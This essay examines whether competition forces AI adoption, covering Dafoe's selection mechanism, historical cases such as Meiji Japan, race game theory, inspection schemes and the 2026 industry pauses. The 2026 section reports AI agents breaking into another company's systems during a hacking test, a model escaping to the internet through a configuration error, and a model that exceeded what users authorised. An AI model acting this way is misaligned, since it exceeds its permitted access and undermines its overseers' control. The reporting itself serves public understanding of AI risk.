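Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism explains why rivals often won't leave a society alone once it falls behind. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he agrees with critics of determinism that a technology only opens a door. The critics often add that nobody has to walk through it, but he argues that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

In his mechanism, every group can ignore a new capability until one group starts using it. That group gains food, money or fighting strength, which it can spend on growing or on taking land from its neighbours. Neighbours that copy the technology keep up, while those that don't lose resources to the group that has it, which may eventually absorb them. The technology spreads either way, even if most people would rather it had never appeared.

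Dafoe describes several layers of constraint. Two people in a workshop can build whatever they like, but for their design to spread everywhere, somebody has to pay for it, so it must survive economic competition. A society that does well in trade may still lose a war. In his thesis, Dafoe added that a society might win its wars and still ruin the environment it depends on. These limits leave plenty of room for taste and argument. The theory doesn't predict the shape of bicycles or which gods people worship, unless these affect how rich or strong a society is.

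Bertram makes a similar argument from within Marxism in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*. He argues that a higher level of technology makes a society more likely to survive conflict and competition. Framing this as a probability is sensible, since the side with worse weapons sometimes wins.

### Selection and imitation

A technology can spread because the groups without it shrink or disappear (selection), or because those groups learn to use it (imitation). Dafoe's mechanism includes both, but they depend on different conditions.

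Selection can work without anyone understanding why the winners won, but it requires groups that stay different long enough to affect their survival, winners that pass on their methods, and a fair number of losers that don't survive. Imitation can happen within a few years without any group perishing, but someone in the weaker group has to notice the gap and trace it to the right cause. The group also needs the skills and materials to copy the method, and its leaders have to overcome opposition from people at home who would lose by the change. Buying the equipment is seldom enough. According to a passage on the Dupuy Institute's website, no new weapon except nuclear weapons ever altered the balance of power until an army had built it into a new system of tactics.

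Wars are rare in most people's lives, so Dafoe thinks that much of the pressure works through anticipation. He borrows the term "vicarious selection" from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing planes, and governments likewise reform their armies because they imagine losing a future war. The comparison slightly overstates how well governments can check their predictions. Engineers find out whether the wind tunnel results were right when the plane flies, but a government that adopts a technology to meet an imaginary threat may never learn that the threat was imaginary. Dafoe grants that someone could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

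One of Dafoe's examples is Britain's electricity supply. Britain long had local power stations under local control, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and the country chose a national grid. But Britain was already building the grid in the late 1920s, so ordinary peacetime costs must have been a large part of the reason for the change.

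### How long selection takes

Biologists have a standard equation for how fast a better-adapted type takes over a population, and it works for societies too. Let *p* be the share of all resources that adopters of a technology hold, and let *s* be the number of percentage points by which they outgrow everyone else each year. Then

dp/dt = s·p(1−p).

The share rises slowly at first, because there are few adopters to grow. It rises fastest at 50% and slows again when few holdouts remain. The odds, p/(1−p), grow exponentially at the rate *s*. Going from a 1% share to a 99% share raises the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so this takes about 9.19/*s* years.

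| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 230 | 460 |
| 7% | 66 | 131 |
| 20% | 23 | 46 |
| 30% | 15 | 31 |

China's economy grew roughly seven points a year faster than the world's in the three decades after 1980, one of the most remarkable runs of growth in history. AI forecasters commonly set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. The outcome depends on which row AI belongs in. Suppose the world splits evenly between countries that automate fully and countries that refuse. If automation adds two points of growth a year, the refusers still hold 27% of the world's resources after fifty years. If it adds twenty points, they hold less than a hundredth of one per cent. So someone who expects AI to be about as useful as earlier technologies can accept Dafoe's mechanism and still think that a country could decline AI for a century.

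The equation also describes shares, so a holdout whose economy stays the same size while others grow can see its share fall toward zero without losing anything it had. Its people are harmed only if the adopters use their larger resources to seize its land, outbid it for fuel or dictate terms to it. The adopters may well do so, but showing that they would requires a separate argument.

Adoption through imitation can follow the same curve if holdouts copy at a rate that depends on how many adopters they see. In that case, *s* measures how fast people learn and replace equipment. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that electric motors went from slightly under 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55% in 1919, which fits an *s* of about 16% a year. Electrified factories could hardly have grown 16 percentage points a year faster than the others for two decades,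 so most of the spread must have come from owners replacing their steam engines. A technology with a modest advantage can therefore spread in decades if it is easy to copy. The growth advantage determines the speed of adoption only where holdouts can't or won't learn.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that nobody chose and that competitive pressure caused. It was probably bad for most people who lived through it. Dafoe believes that the median person's health and welfare fell between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. In many regions, the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of the foragers before them, and their teeth are worse.

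Farmers could be sicker than foragers and still displace them, because land planted with wheat feeds far more people than the same land used for hunting and gathering. If farming communities grew just half a percentage point a year faster than foraging ones, they would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 1,800 years. The real process was at least that slow, as farming took around three thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain. Ancient DNA suggests that in much of Europe it spread mainly with the farmers, whose ancestors came from Anatolia and who gradually mixed with local foragers. Farming seems to have spread there much more because farmers outgrew and absorbed foragers than because foragers copied them.

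But competition explains the spread of farming better than its origin. A family may plant a field because it expects to eat better next winter. More of its children survive, and after some generations there are too many people for the land to support by foraging. This could have happened without anyone choosing it and without any rival group nearby. Under either explanation, a technology can take over even though it makes the average person worse off, so it isn't safe to assume that people will turn down AI if it turns out to be bad for them.

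### Perry in Japan

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately gone against what competition favoured and found one in Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, the Japanese gave up most of their firearms and had little contact with foreigners. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived to open the country to trade, with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He told them he would return in a year with more ships.

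After fifteen years of upheaval, the Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought a new government to power in the emperor's name. It set out to learn everything it could about Western industry, and sent people abroad to collect books on the industrial arts. In 1905 Japan won a war against Russia. The reforms also broke the old social order. *On Guns and other Devices* explains that aristocratic rule had rested on superior fighting ability, which counted for little once an ordinary man with a gun could kill a samurai. When reactionary samurai rebelled against the Meiji government, a citizen army with rifles defeated them.

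Japan's adoption of Western industry is one of the clearest historical cases of Dafoe's mechanism. The United States didn't conquer Japan, because a show of force was enough to prompt imitation. Japan also had people who could study and reproduce a foreign industry, unlike many other countries that faced Western gunboats.

The timing is less helpful to determinists. For over two hundred years, Japan's rulers kept to a choice that competition should have forced them to abandon. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that they could do so because Japan is an island and was hard to invade, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. That seems right. A society can hold out against competition for longer if it is harder to reach, but an ocean offers little protection against a rival's software.

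### Two centuries of data

Japan is only one country, chosen because its story is clear. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad test the idea on nearly 160 countries and twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. They measure adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person, such as kilometres of railway. They stop counting a technology when its use begins to fall in the country that uses it most, so that sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrives doesn't count as a failure to adopt technology.

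Their theory is about governments under pressure from two sides. Firms that would lose by a new technology lobby against it, and the government also fears losing a dispute with another state. When a few states are far stronger than the rest, a little more technology seldom changes who backs down. When states are closely matched, it can decide the matter, so governments have more reason to overrule the lobbies. Milner and Solstad therefore expect faster adoption when power is less concentrated. They measure concentration as

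C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)],

where *n* is the number of states and πᵢ is state *i*'s average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. *C* is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In practice it moved between 0.22 and 0.42.

A regression on 82,567 observations, with controls for war, civil war, democracy and how close other users of the technology were, gives a coefficient of −0.336 on concentration. If concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the average growth in adoption rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. As their theory predicts, the effect gets about 20% larger when Milner and Solstad drop televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

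Concentration has one value for the whole world each year, so those 82,567 observations contain only 188 separate values of it, and each year's value is close to the last. The standard error of 0.029 is therefore probably too small. Milner and Solstad also ran the test with one observation a year. The relationship held, but the coefficient shrank by about a third when they controlled for the worldwide spread of democracy. They then used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another beyond what its own past predicts. Past concentration helped predict adoption, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that technology was driving the balance of power in the short run, though a third cause could still have affected both.

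For over a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways. Landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents thought trains would spread cholera. Private schemes had failed too. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to pay. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Everyone had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the fear of war was new. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

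If these estimates are about right, competition has a large effect on how fast a technology spreads and a smaller one on the eventual outcome. At the average rate, use of a technology per person grows tenfold in about 54 years. That takes 41 years in the more competitive world and 79 in a world one standard deviation less competitive than average. Technology spreads in all three cases, which gives determinism some support, but it also means that something besides fear of rivals, such as ordinary usefulness, accounts for much of the adoption.

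Milner and Solstad think their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as the equipment for making computer chips. Powerful states sometimes agree to keep such technology from other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Other countries may then be unable to adopt it even if they want to.

### Electricity and the slow armies

Wanting a technology and being able to buy it may still not be enough to adopt it. Ding and Dafoe studied how armed forces took up electricity, which they treat as the model of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies. They argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but late, and partly by raising industrial output.

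Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but by 1914 only about half the British battle fleet had centrally directed electric firing, and radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, did not prove its worth until the Second World War. Some of the delay was technical, but much of it was human. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw that a captain with a radio would have to take orders from the shore. It was also not obvious what to copy. Popular writers expected electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor whom Ding and Dafoe rank among the most far-sighted observers, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

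Russia tried hard to keep up and failed. Its army trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment. In 1904, Russian forces were the first to jam enemy radio in war. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its transformers and measuring instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

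Ding and Dafoe address the objection that Russia was simply poor, or its army badly run, by looking at submarines, which a navy could operate with a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, and some of its boats were as good as any abroad. They conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. The comparison is clever, but it covers only two countries, and the technologies overlap, since Russia's submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines.

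In 2021, Ding and Dafoe guessed that if AI kept to electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. But electricity mattered in war well before it finished spreading. British codebreakers, for example, were reading German radio messages in the First World War. AI is also easier to adopt in some respects, because it runs on computers and networks that armies already own and doesn't require rebuilding factories around a new power source. Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity. The 2050s therefore look more like a slow scenario than a central forecast. Their point about Russia, that competition can make a government desperate for a technology without making it able to use it, applies better to AI.

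### Objections to the mechanism

Milner and Solstad chose their twenty technologies partly because many countries came to use them, so a technology that most governments looked at and declined could not be in the data. Their study can therefore show that competition speeds the spread of successful technologies, but not that it makes a technology succeed. A fairer test would start from a capability that gave somebody a large advantage, list everyone who could have adopted it, and find out what became of those who refused. For nineteenth-century gunboats, the result would probably favour Dafoe, because it is hard to name a society within their range that ignored them and kept its independence. Nobody seems to have run this test for technologies with smaller advantages.

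Conquest has also become rare, with very few states absorbed by a neighbour since 1945. Wiblin asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really plans its cities and houses out of fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, but replied that claiming to be falling behind an adversary is still a way to push through domestic reforms in almost any country.

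He is right, but the reply changes the theory. If states seldom die, selection among them is weak, and the mechanism depends on imitation, which in turn depends on what leaders believe about their rivals. Leaders can be wrong or change their minds. Selection is strong among companies because they go bankrupt, but companies compete under rules that governments write, and a rule that binds every company in a market removes the advantage of ignoring it. Determinists about AI therefore have to rely on competition between states, where the threat of elimination is weakest.

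Competition has also failed to remove some wasteful and harmful practices. Governments, for example, protect old industries for decades. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. The selection equation shows how such practices can persist. A practice that lowers a society's annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point would take about 9,200 years to fall from 99% to 1%, and in that time the society might be conquered, or do very well, for unrelated reasons. This does not refute Dafoe's mechanism, but the mechanism works only on large differences, so Barnett and colleagues were prudent to restrict their claim to overwhelming advantages.

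### Whether industrial societies grew alike

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers, American scholars of labour and industry, predicted that societies that adopted the same technology would become alike. They reasoned that modern industry needs skilled workers, so countries build schools. Workers have to move to where the jobs are, so cities grow and ties to the village loosen. Big workplaces need managers, and rules that managers and workers can both accept. Kerr and colleagues knew that countries had started under very different elites, from dynasties to revolutionary intellectuals, but they expected the differences to fade into what they called pluralistic industrialism, in which educated workers, large organisations and a strong state would bargain over details and stop fighting about ideology.

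Much of this came true. Every rich country has mass schooling, large cities, salaried managers and a big state. The predicted pluralism is more doubtful. China has industrialised on an enormous scale under a single party. The Soviet Union collapsed, whereas readers of Kerr and colleagues might have expected it to drift gradually toward the American model.

In *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Peter Hall and David Soskice gave a reason why differences between national economies last. They distinguished liberal market economies such as the United States, where firms rely on markets and contracts, from coordinated market economies such as Germany, where firms also rely on long relationships with banks, unions and each other. The parts of each system support one another. A German company can spend three years training an apprentice because industry-wide wage agreements make it harder for rivals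 to hire him away with higher pay, and patient lenders let the company keep him through a recession. An American company that copied only the apprenticeships would lose its trainees to competitors.

Competition doesn't have to make countries alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 10 if its training and finance are both coordinated or both liberal, and 7 if it mixes the two. Competition will then put mixed economies at a disadvantage, but it won't favor either pure type over the other. Hall and Soskice argued that international trade can even widen the difference, because German firms do best at steadily improving complex products and American firms at radical innovation.

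Later evidence has weakened their account. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor found in 2004 that the predicted pattern in patents depended heavily on including the United States. Germany has since become less coordinated, and industry-wide wage agreements cover fewer of its workers than in the 1990s. Still, sixty years after Kerr and colleagues wrote, France and South Korea both have modern industries, but France spends about twice as large a share of its national income on public social programmes. Using similar machinery seems to have made countries much more alike in how they organise production than in how they divide the proceeds.

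Even the similarities that did emerge between industrial societies may be a poor guide to AI. Kerr and colleagues argued that industry changed society because it needed educated workers, who could then demand a say. The differences Hall and Soskice described between economies are also largely about how firms train, pay and keep their staff. Both accounts depend on firms needing workers, and machines that did nearly all the work would remove that need.

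## Why rivals race, and when they stop

Competition can force a technology on everyone only if the competitors fail to agree to leave it alone. Premise 3 is that they will fail. The usual argument for this premise comes from simple game theory, which can also be used to work out when the argument fails.

Suppose two developers must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race toward a more powerful AI or wait until they understand it better. If both wait, each gets 3. If both race, they spend more and take less care, so each gets 1. If one races alone, it wins the market and gets 4 while the other gets 0. Racing is better whether the rival waits (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Promising to wait doesn't help, since each developer would gain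 by breaking the promise.

Now add a chance *p* that racing ends in a disaster worth 0 to both. One developer's expected payoffs become:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4(1 − p) | 1 − p |

If *p* is above 1/4, a lone racer expects less than 3, so neither developer wants to race if the other waits. But if the other races, racing is still better than waiting, because 1 − *p* is more than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

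A developer does better to wait if it thinks the chance *q* that its rival will wait is greater than (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). The more dangerous the race is, the less the developer needs to trust its rival for waiting to be the better choice. The threshold is about 78% when *p* is 0.3, 33% when *p* is 0.5, and 8% when *p* is 0.8.

Waiting is harder to justify when there are more developers. Suppose there are five, *p* is 0.5, and a single racer ruins the outcome for everyone who waits. Waiting then makes sense for a developer only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that all four others will wait. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to wait, each must be at least 76% likely to do so.

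The outcome also depends heavily on what happens to the loser. In the table, a developer who waits while the rival succeeds is as badly off as after a disaster. If the loser instead got 1.5, perhaps because it could copy the winner a year later, then for any *p* above 1/4 waiting would be better whatever the rival did, and racing would no longer be a stable outcome.

The developers may also disagree about *p*, in which case the more optimistic one determines whether both race. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 50%, the optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist, knowing this, races too, because half a chance of 1 is better than nothing.

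Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of 1/4. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts ranked AI races among the five most severe of 24 risks and put the chance that racing causes catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if nobody adds new safeguards. But the survey counted harm as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a large country would survive, so 16.6% can't simply be used as *p*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

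Real developers also compete more than once. Even if *p* is zero, two rivals can keep waiting if each threatens to race forever after the other's first betrayal. With these payoffs, the threat works if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. It could sustain an agreement about ordinary model releases, but not if the winner of the next round expects that no one will be able to punish it.

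### How much safety a racer gives up

Developers choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how carefully to race for any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

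A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is small, a mediocre team can overtake a brilliant one by dropping its precautions.

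Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own safety level. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and that win is now riskier by ε. Teams stop cutting when *se*/μ equals 1/*n*, which gives

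s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the answer is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams gamble more. If everyone knows everything, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up matters. Call it Δ. The runner-up could win by undercutting the leader's safety by more than Δ, but it will not bother if the added risk costs more than the win is worth. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

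s = Δ/e,

again up to 1, and the strongest team wins.

Putting numbers into their formulas, with μ at 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every case safer. Raising μ also lowers the danger. With two teams at an enmity of 1, doubling μ to 2 reduces the three figures to 0%, 33% and 42%. Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

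Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. It is less clear which of the other two conditions is more dangerous. At the lower level of enmity in the table, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

The percentages mean little, since the model draws its teams from a uniform distribution and real AI laboratories don't follow one. The model also leaves out most of what would let rivals stop. Its teams all have to enter the race, none can sign an agreement, and nothing goes wrong until one of them wins. In practice, accidents happen during development, and the developer responsible has to answer for them.

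An AI company later adopted a policy close to the model's formula for the leader's safety. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That is a promise to take precautions in proportion to Δ. A developer with this policy may be very careful when it is well ahead, but the policy offers the least protection in a close race, where the model predicts the most danger.

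### A race that defeats itself

When the racers are states, the loser may fear for its survival as well as its profits. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every intellectual task) argue that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise but argue that it is a reason not to race. They also assume that states understand what is at stake and put their own survival first.

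If superintelligence would let the United States disable China's nuclear deterrent, China has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps through sabotage, hacking or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but then America would have no rival to race against. America might hide the project, but this is unlikely to work for something that needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. They cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and others in which states that fell behind regularly went to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

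Another problem with racing is that the leader gains little if rivals can steal its trained model, but security good enough to stop them gives them more reason to attack.

Even if the project survives all this, an AI that can overwhelm every army on Earth can also overwhelm the country that built it. Its abilities would have to grow very fast to gain such an advantage before anyone caught up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If people do learn to control it, the few who give it orders would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own.

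Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Their description implies that a lone defector gets 2 and its victim 0, but their printed table, read by the usual convention, swaps these two numbers. With the corrected numbers, a state does better to cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. If that were right, even quite poor inspections could be good enough.

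But another example in the same paper is much less reassuring. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad in America's view as losing control. The United States builds superintelligence because the first risk is smaller. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it. If the total danger of racing were 30%, the United States would still need to be 70% sure.

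The difference comes from what a successful race is worth. In the stag hunt, even a state that races alone does far worse than one that cooperates, whereas in the survival example, a state that races and keeps control of its AI loses nothing. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect inspections therefore depends on the dangers being extreme and on both governments believing that they are. The people they are trying to persuade often don't believe that the dangers are extreme or that both governments think so.

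Treating a state as one player can also hide conflicts between the interests of its leader and its citizens. A president who would control the superintelligence might see the concentration of power as a benefit, and citizens would then bear a risk that their leader was happy to take. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but such arguments depend on the leader's interests matching the nation's.

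### What an inspector would have to see

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is. Inspectors mainly need to find out whether a rival is racing at all, so the result may not count against inspections as much as it seems to. But it may be hard to find out whether a rival is racing without also learning how capable it is.

This is an old problem in arms control. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare, even though arms are expensive, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help the other side in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this trade-off is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian forms look alike. AI in general has both features. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence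 has neither until someone builds it, because building it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see.

That was a reasonable view in December 2024, but an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, and they can use the same chips to serve customers by day and train a new model by night. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

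Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have proposed a way to do this, called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, say that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. They say the first inspection hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. They also say a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

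Under the plan, the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and be able to check what the other was doing. Developers would publish their training methods. The two countries would hold AI at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and allow superintelligence only around 2040, or later if nobody had learned to control it.

Kokotajlo points out that a long pause makes cheating more tempting. Factories keep making chips, so if the agreement collapsed after some years, the racers would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as at the start. In the two-player game, the gain from racing alone would grow every year. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. A government that had just broken the treaty might not let anyone do this, and Plan A probably depends more on that clause than on the inspection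 devices.

### The pauses of 2026

Before the summer of 2026, the case for premise 3 looked strong. Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety, had made its promise to pause conditional on being ahead. Then in July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, many people already worried about control were alarmed to learn that OpenAI had been training models for months while the models shared a makeshift message board.

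By 19 August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, could compare the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Each one stopped something different, for its own reasons:

| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
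|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in late summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date |
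| Anthropic | The main training run for its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their enclosures, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised.

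All of these steps were unilateral, and in the simple prisoner's dilemma no developer would have taken them. One explanation is that they required little sacrifice. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and six weeks is about 12%. No developer has yet given up a whole generation of models to give the others time to think. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during Anthropic's delay and will make up some of the lost time.

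Another explanation is that racing had become riskier for the company doing it. A developer whose agents attack somebody else's computers faces investigations, angry customers and perhaps lawsuits, even if its rivals behave worse. OpenAI had good reasons to fix its own safeguards whether or not anyone else stopped. If so, its pauses are evidence that accidents can slow a race, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model, but weak evidence that a company would stop because of a danger it hadn't yet experienced.

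Anthropic's delay is the better test, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused it. He wanted the next model to meet a higher standard of safety than the company could yet offer. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to security, monitoring and related work, and over a hundred more employees were following. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. The delay will be much more informative if Anthropic does extend it, particularly if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

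### Whether the rivals gained

Two of OpenAI's rivals introduced new models during its 11-day pause in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026). The pause was too short to have a visible effect on any company's results, and because developers prepare such models for months, both would probably have appeared at about the same time without it.

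A clearer gain may have come from the stock market. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported in mid-September that both companies had been heading for record-breaking share offerings, and that OpenAI would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and, according to UA.News, raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public. Some of that money might have gone to OpenAI if both had been selling shares, though nobody can say how much.

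Anthropic announced its own delay eleven days after the listing. A cynic could say that it waited until it had the money, but a company that has just sold shares to the public also has a lot to lose by telling investors that its next product will be late. Either way, a developer with $81 billion in new funds can afford a delay better than most, so a poorer rival may not follow its example.

Nobody has shown that a rival overtook a developer because that developer paused. This is mildly encouraging, but the pauses were so short that even someone who sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma would have expected them to have little effect.

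### From promises to law

Several leaders of the AI race asked in 2026 for someone to restrain it. An open letter called on the industry to prepare to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced development if necessary. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) adds that those three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

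On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

The speakers gave up very little by making the September statements. Such statements can still be useful in a stag hunt, where each player only wants reassurance that the others will wait, but they are worthless in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that means to race would say the same thing. We can tell the two cases apart by whether the speakers ask for something that would bind them.

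On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside each laboratory. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to stop a training run or keep a model off the market. Ya Libnan reports that he argued only a law could make every company comply. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

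Unlike a promise, a law can make racing the worse choice. Suppose that in the two-player game a government imposes a fine worth more than 1 on anyone who races. A lone racer then gets less than 3, and a racer facing another racer gets less than 0. Waiting is now better whatever the rival does, even if the chance of disaster is zero, so the developers no longer need to trust each other or agree about the danger. According to Fudan University's summary of an earlier proposal, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind commercially and achieves little for safety, so a pause should bind well-resourced laboratories in several countries at once and be open to checks.

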